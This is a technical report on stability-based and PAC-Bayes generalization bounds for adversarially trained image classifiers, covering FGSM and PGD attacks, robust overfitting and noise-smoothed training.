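# Algorithmic stability and PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for adversarially robust learning

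## Adversarial risk and two ways to bound the generalization gap

Adversarially robust learning is machine learning that deals with inputs someone has altered on purpose. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The usual defence is to train the classifier on altered inputs. This helps, but the trained model resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on that difference.

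This report covers two families of such theorems. Algorithmic stability measures how much a training procedure's output changes when one training example changes. PAC-Bayes analysis (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") takes a probability distribution over models and penalizes its distance from a distribution fixed in advance. Both theories are older than adversarial training. In 2021, Xing and colleagues applied algorithmic stability to adversarial training, and Viallard, Vidot and colleagues applied PAC-Bayes analysis to it in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*.

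### Adversarial loss, attacks and training

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the model's loss on that example. The adversarial loss is the largest loss that a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can cause:

$$h(\theta; x, y) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y).$$

The norm measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change. A common setting for images is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

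The adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the expected adversarial loss on new data. The empirical adversarial risk $\hat R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the average adversarial loss over the $n$ training examples, and the robust generalization gap is $R_\varepsilon(\theta) - \hat R_\varepsilon(\theta)$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the share of inputs that the model mislabels under at least one permitted perturbation. This is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker may leave $x$ unchanged.

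Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

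For a linear loss $w \cdot x$, the sign step raises the loss by $\varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots)$, which is the most any permitted change can achieve. Tiny changes to many inputs can therefore add up to a large change in the output. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so with weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the output can move by almost 1.

Networks are not linear, and one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues built into adversarial training in 2017, takes many short steps instead. It begins at a random perturbation $u^{(0)}$ within the permitted range and repeats

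$$u^{(j+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(u^{(j)} + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x + u^{(j)}, y)\big),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\Big),$$

where $s$ is the attack's own step size and clipping pulls any coordinate that has left the range back to its edge. PGD usually finds worse perturbations than FGSM, but it has no guarantee of finding the worst. When a paper reports "robust error", it means error against some particular attack, and that figure can only understate the error against a perfect attacker.

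Adversarial training runs gradient descent on the adversarial loss, using the attack to approximate the maximum in that loss. At each step, the algorithm takes a training example (or a small batch), attacks the current model, and updates $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed input. It reruns the attack from scratch after every update because a perturbation that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones.

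### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners tend to train for as long as they can afford. Test error typically keeps falling even after the network fits its training data perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training breaks this habit. They repeated the standard PGD experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), robust test error reached 43.2%. Then it rose, and by the end of training it was 51.4%, while robust training loss continued to fall. They named the effect robust overfitting, and found it on every data set they tried:

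| Data set | Norm | Best robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The finding cast doubt on much earlier work. TRADES, a 2019 method that trades ordinary error against robust error, had reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which seemed a clear advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched it by stopping plain PGD training early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error also rose, to 50.6%. Choosing the stopping point on the test set biases the result, so they also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images, on a smaller network. This gave 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best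 on the test set.

Of the other remedies tested, only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 40.2% robust test error. Smoother learning-rate schedules still overfitted, and their lowest error was higher. Weight penalties and two popular kinds of data augmentation all ended with higher error than early stopping. Wider networks had lower robust test error overall, but at every width the error still rose late in training.

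The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust training and test performance at one point in training, while robust overfitting occurs when robust test performance falls as training performance continues to improve. Early stopping avoids this decline but can still leave a wide gap. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) made the same point about the regularization methods of 2020 and 2021. A theorem that bounds the gap therefore does not necessarily explain the decline.

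### Why counting models fails

The simplest bound applies to a model chosen before looking at any data, with a loss between 0 and 1. The model's losses on $n$ independent examples are then independent draws, so their average is unlikely to be far from the true mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. This holds for both the ordinary and the adversarial loss.

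A trained model depends on the data, so that argument does not cover it. The old repair is to demand that the inequality hold for every candidate model at once. For $M$ candidates the penalty becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

as Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it. The term $\ln M$ is the price of picking one model out of $M$. For a network it is ruinous. Take 11 million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers and 50,000 training images: $\ln M$ is about 244 million, and the penalty comes to about 49. An error rate cannot exceed 1 in any case, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is 1 or more and rules nothing out.

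Bounds based on the size of a model class remain vacuous for the full parameter space of a deep network, even with more refined measures of size than counting models, according to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) is a little more hopeful. It lists both negative results and positive signs, and says it is still unclear whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks. Stability and PAC-Bayes avoid the problem by not treating all models alike. Stability considers only what the training algorithm outputs, and PAC-Bayes penalizes some models less than others.

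### Stability

Stability proofs for gradient descent rely on three properties of the loss as a function of $\theta$. A loss is $L$-Lipschitz if it changes by at most $L$ times the change in $\theta$. For example, $|\theta|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but $\theta^2$ is not Lipschitz on the whole line because its slope grows without limit. A loss is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph; $\theta^2$ is convex and $\sin\theta$ is not. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in $\theta$. The function $\theta^2$ is 2-smooth, but $|\theta|$ is not $\beta$-smooth for any $\beta$ because its slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero.

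The maximum of smooth functions may not be smooth. For example, $\theta$ and $-\theta$ are smooth, but their maximum, $|\theta|$, is not differentiable at 0. The adversarial loss is a maximum over a ball of perturbations, and Xiao and colleagues identify its lack of smoothness as a major obstacle to using the standard stability argument.

Now let $A$ be a training algorithm, possibly a randomized one, and let $A(S)$ be the parameters it returns on a training set $S$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\gamma$ if, for every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in one example, and for every possible test example $z = (x,y)$,

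$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \gamma.$$

The expectation is over only the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. Uniform argument stability bounds the expected distance between the parameters learned from $S$ and $S'$, $\mathbb{E}_A\|A(S) - A(S')\|$. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters, multiplying this bound by $L$ gives a bound on uniform stability.

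For example, an algorithm that returns the mean of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 is very stable, because replacing one number moves the mean by at most $1/n$. An algorithm that memorizes its training labels and guesses elsewhere is not stable at all, because removing an example can raise the loss on that example from 0 to 1.

Stability bounds the expected generalization gap. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) give a short proof that allows for randomized algorithms. Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a training set, and let $z_1', \dots, z_n'$ be $n$ fresh examples drawn independently of $S$. Let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$.

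The expected training loss is the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S); z_i)$. The examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ come from the same distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S); z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i').$$

On the right, the algorithm has trained on $z_i'$ and we test it on $z_i'$, exactly as before. The expected risk, meanwhile, is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S); z_i')$ for any $i$, because $z_i'$ is new to a model trained on $S$. Subtracting one from the other gives

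$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S)) - \hat R(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\big] \le \gamma.$$

Each term on the right compares two models, trained on sets that differ in one example, at a single test point. Uniform stability bounds this difference. The argument uses neither convexity nor smoothness, so it holds unchanged with the adversarial loss $h$ in place of $\ell$, provided the algorithm is stable with respect to $h$. The remaining step is to prove this stability, which requires convexity and smoothness.

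Hardt and colleagues did so for stochastic gradient descent, which updates $\theta$ on one randomly chosen example at a time. Imagine two runs with the same starting point and the same random choices, on training sets that differ in one example. At most steps, with probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs use an identical example. If the loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth and the step size $\alpha$ is at most $2/\beta$, such a step never pushes the two parameter vectors further apart. The function $\theta^2$ makes this concrete: a gradient step multiplies $\theta$, and hence the distance between two runs, by $1 - 2\alpha$, whose absolute value is at most 1 exactly when $\alpha \le 1 = 2/\beta$. With probability $1/n$ the runs use different examples. Each run then moves by at most $\alpha L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha L$. The expected distance therefore rises by at most $2\alpha L/n$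 per step, and after $T$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_T'\| \le \frac{2L\alpha T}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma \le \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$, 50,000 examples and ten passes through them, the bound on the gap is 0.2, and ten more passes would add another 0.2. At a fixed number of passes, $T$ grows in proportion to $n$, so adding data lowers the bound only if the step size also shrinks.

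The same paper also covers strongly convex and non-convex losses. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, the two runs move closer together at each shared step, and the bound no longer depends on $T$. Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to $1 + \alpha\beta$, and this compounds over many steps. However, the runs are identical until they reach the example on which the data sets differ, which usually takes many steps. If the step size at step $t$ is at most $c/t$ for some constant $c$, the steps are small by then, and Hardt and colleagues show that the stability constant is of order $T^{1 - 1/(\beta c + 1)}/n$. Both arguments require a smooth loss. For example, $|\theta|$ is not smooth at zero, and two runs at $0.01$ and $-0.01$ that take a shared step of size $0.1$ land at $-0.09$ and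 $0.09$, nine times as far apart as before.

### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over models. The prior $P$ is a distribution fixed before seeing the sample used in the bound, and the posterior $Q$ is one chosen afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule, and $P$ need not express anyone's beliefs. The bound still holds if the prior is a bad choice, but it is weaker.

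The penalty for moving from $P$ to $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives weight to models that $P$ rules out. If $P$ spreads its weight evenly over $M$ models and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, the same term as in the counting bound. It is smaller if $Q$ spreads its weight over more than one of these models. When $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and centres a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The number of parameters does not appear in this formula, which is a large part of the method's appeal for neural networks.

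There are two ways to predict with a posterior $Q$ over models. The Gibbs classifier draws a new model from $Q$ for each input and returns that model's prediction. Its error rate is the Gibbs risk $R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}[R(\theta)]$, the average error of models drawn from $Q$. The majority vote is deterministic. It weights the models' predictions by $Q$ and returns the label with the most total weight. In a two-class problem, the error of the majority vote is at most twice the Gibbs risk, because if the majority vote is wrong on an input, models with at least half the weight are wrong there, and the Gibbs classifier errs with probability at least one half.

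The factor of two can be very pessimistic. Suppose three equally weighted models each fail on a different third of the inputs. Their Gibbs risk is 1/3, so the factor-two bound on the vote's risk is 2/3, yet the vote is always right. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, derived sharper bounds that also depend on how often the voters disagree. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, still list the failure to account for diversity among the voters as one of the factor-two bound's main defects.

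The basic theorem concerns the Gibbs risk. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and write $\hat R(Q)$ for the average training error of models drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ examples, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This is the square-root form, which goes back to McAllester. A sharper form, due to Langford and Seeger, measures the difference between two error rates $q$ and $p$ by $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. With the same probability, again for every $Q$ at once,

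$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The square-root form follows from the kl bound by Pinsker's inequality, $2(q-p)^2 \le \mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$. Germain and colleagues show that $2\sqrt n$ can replace $n+1$ inside the logarithm, which tightens the bound slightly.

With $n = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}$ is about 11.5. The square-root penalty is then $\sqrt{21.5/10{,}000}$, or about 0.046, for a KL divergence of 10, and about 0.32 for a divergence of 1,000. A posterior with 5% training error would have an error bound of roughly 10% at the smaller divergence and 37% at the larger. The kl form helps most when training error is close to zero. At exactly zero training error, it lowers the bound from 0.046 to 0.004 when the divergence is 10, and from 0.32 to 0.18 when the divergence is 1,000. At 30% training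 error and a divergence of 10, the kl form gives 0.344 and the square-root form gives 0.346.

It may seem suspicious that one inequality can hold for all posteriors, including those chosen after a long search through the data. Alquier proves a close relative of the theorem in a way that makes the reason visible. For a single fixed $\theta$ and any $\lambda > 0$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{\lambda(R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta))} \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

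Average both sides over $\theta$ drawn from $P$. The prior does not depend on the sample, so one may exchange the two averages and put the one over models inside. Then comes an identity of Donsker and Varadhan, valid for any bounded function $f$ of the parameters:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\, e^{f(\theta)} = \sup_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q} f(\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\}.$$

It turns an average over the prior into a maximum over all posteriors, with the KL divergence as the charge. A last application of Markov's inequality yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $Q$ together,

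$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The maximum over $Q$ is inside the probability, so the bound holds however $Q$ is chosen, even after a search using the sample. The prior must not depend on the sample, because the exchange of averages would then fail, but it may depend on other data that are not part of the sample in the bound. Here $\lambda$ must also be fixed in advance. The square-root and kl forms remove this requirement but add a term in $\ln n$.

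This theorem also applies to the adversarial loss, in which case $R(Q)$ is the average adversarial risk of models drawn from $Q$. But $\hat R(Q)$ is then hard to compute, because it contains a maximum for every model and every training example, and an attack only approximates each maximum from below.

### Two different kinds of guarantee

A stability bound applies to a training algorithm. One can write it down before training, and it relates the gap to quantities a practitioner controls, such as the number of steps and the step size. Evaluating it requires constants like $L$ and $\beta$, which are rarely known for a neural network. In its basic form, the bound also holds only in expectation over training sets. An expected gap of 0.05 could mean no gap on nineteen training sets out of twenty and a gap of 1 on the last, and one can't tell from the theorem which kind of training set one has.

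A PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for every posterior, however it was produced, and does not require convexity or smoothness. After training, one can compute the bound's value from the measured error and the divergence, and Alquier describes bounds of this type as numerical certificates. However, the certificate applies to a randomized classifier or a vote, while most people want to deploy a single network. It also does not explain why one training procedure produces a small divergence and low training error while another does not.

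## The view that the worst-case loss makes training unstable

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, attribute poor robust generalization to kinks in the adversarial loss. Taking the worst perturbation can create these kinks even when the original loss is smooth. Suppose two training runs use datasets that differ in one example. At a kink, their parameters can move further apart even when both runs update on the same example, so the one replaced example can have a much larger effect on the final parameters than it would with a smooth loss.

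### Kinks in linear regression

Take a linear model that predicts $x\cdot\theta$ and has the squared loss $(x\cdot\theta - y)^2$. As a function of $\theta$ this is a smooth bowl. An attacker who can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$ does best to move it along $\theta$, which shifts the prediction by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, and to choose the direction that takes the prediction further from $y$. The adversarial loss is therefore

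$$h(\theta; x, y) = \big(|x\cdot\theta - y| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2 = (x\cdot\theta-y)^2 + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,|x\cdot\theta-y| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first and last terms are smooth. The middle term has a kink at $\theta = 0$ and more kinks wherever $x\cdot\theta = y$.

With one parameter, $x = y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the adversarial loss is $(|\theta - 1| + 0.5|\theta|)^2$. Its slope jumps from $-3$ to $-1$ at $\theta = 0$ and from $-0.5$ to $1.5$ at $\theta = 1$. The slope of the ordinary loss is continuous, with values of $-2$ and $0$ at those points. The kink at $\theta = 1$ is also the minimum of the adversarial loss, so gradient descent moves toward it and, with a fixed step size, then steps back and forth across it.

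Both kinks arise because the attacker's best move changes abruptly. The attacker raises a prediction that is too high and lowers one that is too low. When the fit is exact, both moves are equally good. Xing and colleagues treat this as a general hazard of overfitting, because once a model fits an example almost perfectly, the loss hardly depends on the input and the attack has no clear direction. The kink at $\theta = 0$ exists for any data. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same kink for a logistic loss and notes that it sharpens as $\varepsilon$ grows.

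Smoothing the ordinary loss does not remove the problem. The same three researchers had pointed this out in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) and noted that the adversarial training loss fluctuates instead of falling at every step. Linear classification is a little easier than regression because a logistic loss always falls as the score for the correct label rises. The attacker therefore always pushes that score down, and only the kink at $\theta = 0$ remains. According to *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021), the adversarial loss under an $\ell_2$ attack is smooth on any bounded region that keeps $\|\theta\|$ above some $\theta_{\min} > 0$. However, the smoothness constant contains a term proportional to $\varepsilon/\theta_{\min}$, so the loss bends very sharply near $\theta = 0$.

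An $\ell_\infty$ attack produces more kinks than an $\ell_2$ attack. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) shows that, for a convex loss of a linear prediction, the attacker can shift the prediction by up to $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $\theta$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, so the adversarial loss is $(|x\cdot\theta - y| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_1)^2$. Since $\|\theta\|_1 = |\theta_1| + |\theta_2| + \dots$, there is a kink wherever any weight is zero, as *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) also observes. With two weights, the norm has a kink only at the origin under an $\ell_2$ attack, which training can easily miss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack it has kinks along both axes, and training crosses an axis whenever a weight changes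 sign.

### When the attacker has a single best move

Taking a maximum does not always create kinks. In *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) studied minimax learning, in which one set of variables lowers a loss while another raises it. Examples include adversarial training and the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce fake data and a second to detect it.

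Their favourable case is a loss that is $\mu$-strongly concave in the maximizing variable, which in adversarial training is the perturbation. Each input then has exactly one worst perturbation. If the loss is also $\beta$-smooth in the parameters $\theta$ and the input together, then moving $\theta$ by a distance $s$ moves the worst perturbation by at most $(\beta/\mu)s$. The gradient of the adversarial loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, so it changes by at most $\beta(1 + \beta/\mu)s$.

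The adversarial loss is then smooth, and the proofs of Hardt and colleagues apply with a larger constant. With $\beta = 10$ and $\mu = 1$, the constant rises from 10 to 110, and the largest step size allowed in the convex case falls from 0.2 to about 0.018. If the loss is also strongly convex in $\theta$, Farnia and Ozdaglar obtain a bound of order $1/n$ that does not grow with $T$. For losses not convex in $\theta$, they recover a bound of the form $T^a/n$, where $a < 1$ but approaches 1 as $\beta/\mu$ grows. Xiao and colleagues agree that the usual proof of stability works under this assumption.

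Linear regression does not satisfy the strong concavity condition, because the squared loss is convex in the input. The loss therefore has two peaks at opposite ends of the ball of permitted perturbations. The peaks are equally high when $x\cdot\theta = y$, and the attacker's choice switches from one to the other at that point. Farnia and Ozdaglar note that without strong concavity the maximized loss is in general not smooth, and they give no stability bound for an algorithm that fully solves the inner maximization at each step.

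They do have one for an algorithm that updates both sets of variables together, one step each. Their GAN experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of face photographs, are consistent with this. With 100 maximization steps for every minimization step, a large gap between training and test performance opened after about 30,000 iterations, but with one step of each it did not. If this carried over to adversarial training, it would suggest that training with weaker attacks generalizes better, which is the opposite of what Xing and colleagues conclude. Xing and colleagues reply that the two minimax problems are different. In a GAN, the maximization steps update one network that persists from step to step and is used on all the data, while adversarial training computes a new perturbation for each example.

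### The cost of losing smoothness

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much stability remains when a loss is convex and $L$-Lipschitz but not smooth. Suppose two runs are at $\theta$ and $\theta'$, a distance $d_t$ apart, and take a step on the same example with gradients $g$ and $g'$. The new distance satisfies

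$$d_{t+1}^2 = d_t^2 - 2\alpha\,(g-g')\cdot(\theta-\theta') + \alpha^2\|g-g'\|^2 \le d_t^2 + 4\alpha^2L^2.$$

Convexity ensures that the middle term is never positive, and each gradient has length at most $L$. In the earlier example of $|\theta|$ with a step of 0.1, two runs went from 0.02 apart to 0.18 apart. Their squared distance rose by 0.032, and the inequality allows 0.04.

If the squared distance grows by at most $4\alpha^2L^2$ per step, the distance after $T$ shared steps is at most $2\alpha L\sqrt T$. Steps on the replaced example add a term proportional to $T/n$, as in the smooth case. The full bound is

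$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta'_T\| \le 4L\left(\alpha\sqrt T + \frac{\alpha T}{n}\right).$$

The adversarial loss is convex if the ordinary loss is, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. It also has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the ordinary loss has that constant at every permitted input. Xing and colleagues can therefore apply this theorem directly to adversarial training.

The term $\alpha\sqrt T$ does not contain $n$, so collecting more data does not reduce it. It is the larger of the two terms until $T$ reaches $n^2$. In the earlier example of ten passes through 50,000 examples, the bound rises from 0.2 to about 28.7, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Later authors also object that the new bound does not approach the ordinary bound as the attack shrinks to zero, because it does not contain $\varepsilon$.

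A smaller step size improves stability but slows training. For a convex loss, the standard bound on the remaining training error has a term of order $1/(\alpha T)$ and another of order $\alpha$. For both the training error and the stability bound to be of order $1/\sqrt n$, $\alpha T$ must be at least of order $\sqrt n$ and $\alpha\sqrt T$ at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Dividing the first quantity by the second shows that $\sqrt T$ must be at least of order $n$.

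The choice $T = n^2$ and $\alpha = n^{-3/2}$ achieves this. For $n = 50{,}000$, it requires 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes through the data, with a step size of about $9 \times 10^{-8}$. Each step also needs its own attack, so ten-step PGD would add 25 billion gradient computations. Xing and colleagues, who trained their own CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes, call the theoretical schedule impractical.

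### An example that reaches the bound

An upper bound can be much too pessimistic, so Xing and colleagues also prove a lower bound. There are a convex, differentiable ordinary loss and a perturbation radius for which adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent has an expected distance of at least order

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{T}{n}\right\}\alpha\sqrt T + \frac{\alpha T}{n}.$$

After one pass through the data this matches the upper bound, apart from constants.

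The construction adapts one by Bassily and colleagues. The model has many parameters, all starting at zero. Nearly all the training examples are identical, with every $x_j$ equal to the same tiny positive number. Their loss is a smoothed version of $\max\{0, \max_j(\theta_j - x_j)\}$. This loss is flat at $\theta = 0$, even under attack, so training only on these examples leaves the parameters at zero.

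The second training set contains one different example, whose linear loss raises every parameter very slightly. Once the algorithm has drawn that example, every $\theta_j$ is just above $x_j$. At the next step on a normal example, the attacker's best choice is to use the whole budget on a single coordinate. The gradient step then lowers the matching parameter by about $\alpha$. That coordinate is no longer the best target, so the next attack picks another. After $m$ such steps, $m$ different parameters have each moved by about $\alpha$. These moves are orthogonal, so replacing one example has led the run to a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt m$ from zero.

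This rules out a better bound for all convex, differentiable losses under the same assumptions. But it is weak evidence about any particular training run, because it requires the model to have at least as many parameters as the smaller of $T$ and $1/\alpha^2$ and to start exactly at zero. Bassily and colleagues say that in their own version, a random starting point would keep the runs away from the region that causes the problem.

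The theorem shows that adversarial training can be this unstable on a technically smooth loss, but not that the same run would have been stable without the attack. The first run stays at zero only if the rounding in the loss is finer than $x_j$, which is itself much smaller than the step size. The ordinary loss is therefore smooth only with a constant $\beta$ far above $2/\alpha$, so at that step size the bound of Hardt and colleagues does not apply to ordinary training either.

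### Inexact attacks and non-convex losses

So far the attacker has found the exact worst perturbation. Suppose instead that the attack used in training can miss it by a distance of up to $\Delta$, and that the gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $\kappa$ times a change in the input. Each run's gradient is then off by up to $\kappa\Delta$, and the two errors may point in opposite directions. For convex losses, Xing and colleagues add a term for this, giving a bound of order

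$$L\alpha\sqrt T + \frac{L\alpha T}{n} + \kappa\Delta\,\alpha T.$$

The new attack term is not divided by $n$, because the attack can be wrong on every example, not only the replaced one. Under the schedule of 2.5 billion steps, $\alpha T$ is about 224, so $\kappa\Delta$ would have to be at most about 0.00002 to keep this term down to $1/\sqrt n$.

From this, Xing and colleagues conclude that a more accurate attack gives a better stability bound. That is true of the bound, but I would not read it as a general rule about training. An "attack" that always returns the original input can miss the worst perturbation by the full radius $\varepsilon$, yet training with it is ordinary training, which is stable when the ordinary loss is smooth and the steps are small. The extra term in the bound allows for errors that differ between the two runs in the worst possible way, and a real attack's errors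 may not differ that way.

For non-convex losses they assume bounded parameters and inputs, a gradient that is $\kappa$-Lipschitz in both, and step sizes of at most $c/t$. The expected distance is then of order

$$(\kappa\Delta + L)\left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{c\kappa/(c\kappa+1)}.$$

In the bound of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training, the exponent applies to $T$ but not to $n$. With $c\kappa = 1$ and ten passes over 50,000 examples, and ignoring the other constants, the ordinary bound is $\sqrt T/n$, or about 0.014, while the adversarial bound is $\sqrt{T/n}$, or about 3.2. The adversarial bound is larger because the attacks on a shared example may differ between the two runs, so the proof has to allow the runs to separate at every step, rather than mainly at the one step in $n$ that uses the replaced example.

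This bound becomes small only if $T$ is much smaller than $n$, which means stopping well before the end of the first pass. Xing and colleagues liken this to the finding by Rice and colleagues that adversarial training needs early stopping, although whether instability explains robust overfitting is a separate question. For gradient descent on the full training set, their bound is worse. It is of order $T^{c\kappa}$ and does not depend on $n$, because the replaced example affects the first step.

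### Adding noise to avoid the kinks

If kinks cause the trouble, one remedy is to keep training away from them. In linear regression they occupy a thin set, so a small random displacement will usually miss it. Xing and colleagues build this into adversarial training. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a training example and adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate of its input.
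2. It makes a copy of the current parameters and adds Gaussian noise to each of them.
3. It attacks the noisy input, using the noisy parameters as the model.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss at the noisy parameters and the attacked input.
5. It uses that gradient to update the original parameters, without the noise, and pulls them back to a ball of radius $r$ if they have left it.

The noise is fresh every time and affects the parameters only through the gradient. Let $\xi$ be the typical size of the parameter noise, and draw a zone of width $\zeta$ around the kinks, with $\zeta$ much smaller than $\xi$. Outside the zone the gradient changes by at most $B/\zeta$ times the change in $\theta$, for some $B$. If the step size is at most $\zeta/B$, a shared step outside the zone does not push the two runs apart. Let $P$ be the probability that the noise leaves a training step inside the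 zone. Treating the other constants as fixed, the expected distance between the runs is then of order

$$\left(\sqrt P + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\alpha\sqrt T + \left(\Delta + \frac1n + P\right)\alpha T.$$

The $\alpha\sqrt T$ term remains, but with a small factor in front of it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, 50,000 examples, ten passes, an exact attack and a negligible $P$, the first term falls from about 7.1 to 0.03, and the second is 0.1. But $P$ must be very small, because it also appears multiplied by $\alpha T$, which is 5,000 here. Narrowing the zone lowers $P$ but requires smaller steps. Adding noise also lowers $P$ but makes the fit less accurate, since the guarantee on the training loss worsens in proportion to $\xi$.

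Noise is less effective against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In $d$ dimensions, the chance of landing within $\zeta$ of the single point $\theta = 0$ is of order $(\zeta/\xi)^d$, while the chance that at least one weight lands within $\zeta$ of zero is of order $d\zeta/\xi$. With $d = 10$ and $\zeta/\xi = 0.01$, the first is about $10^{-20}$ and the second about 0.1. The proof still works for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but it gives worse bounds on both stability and training error.

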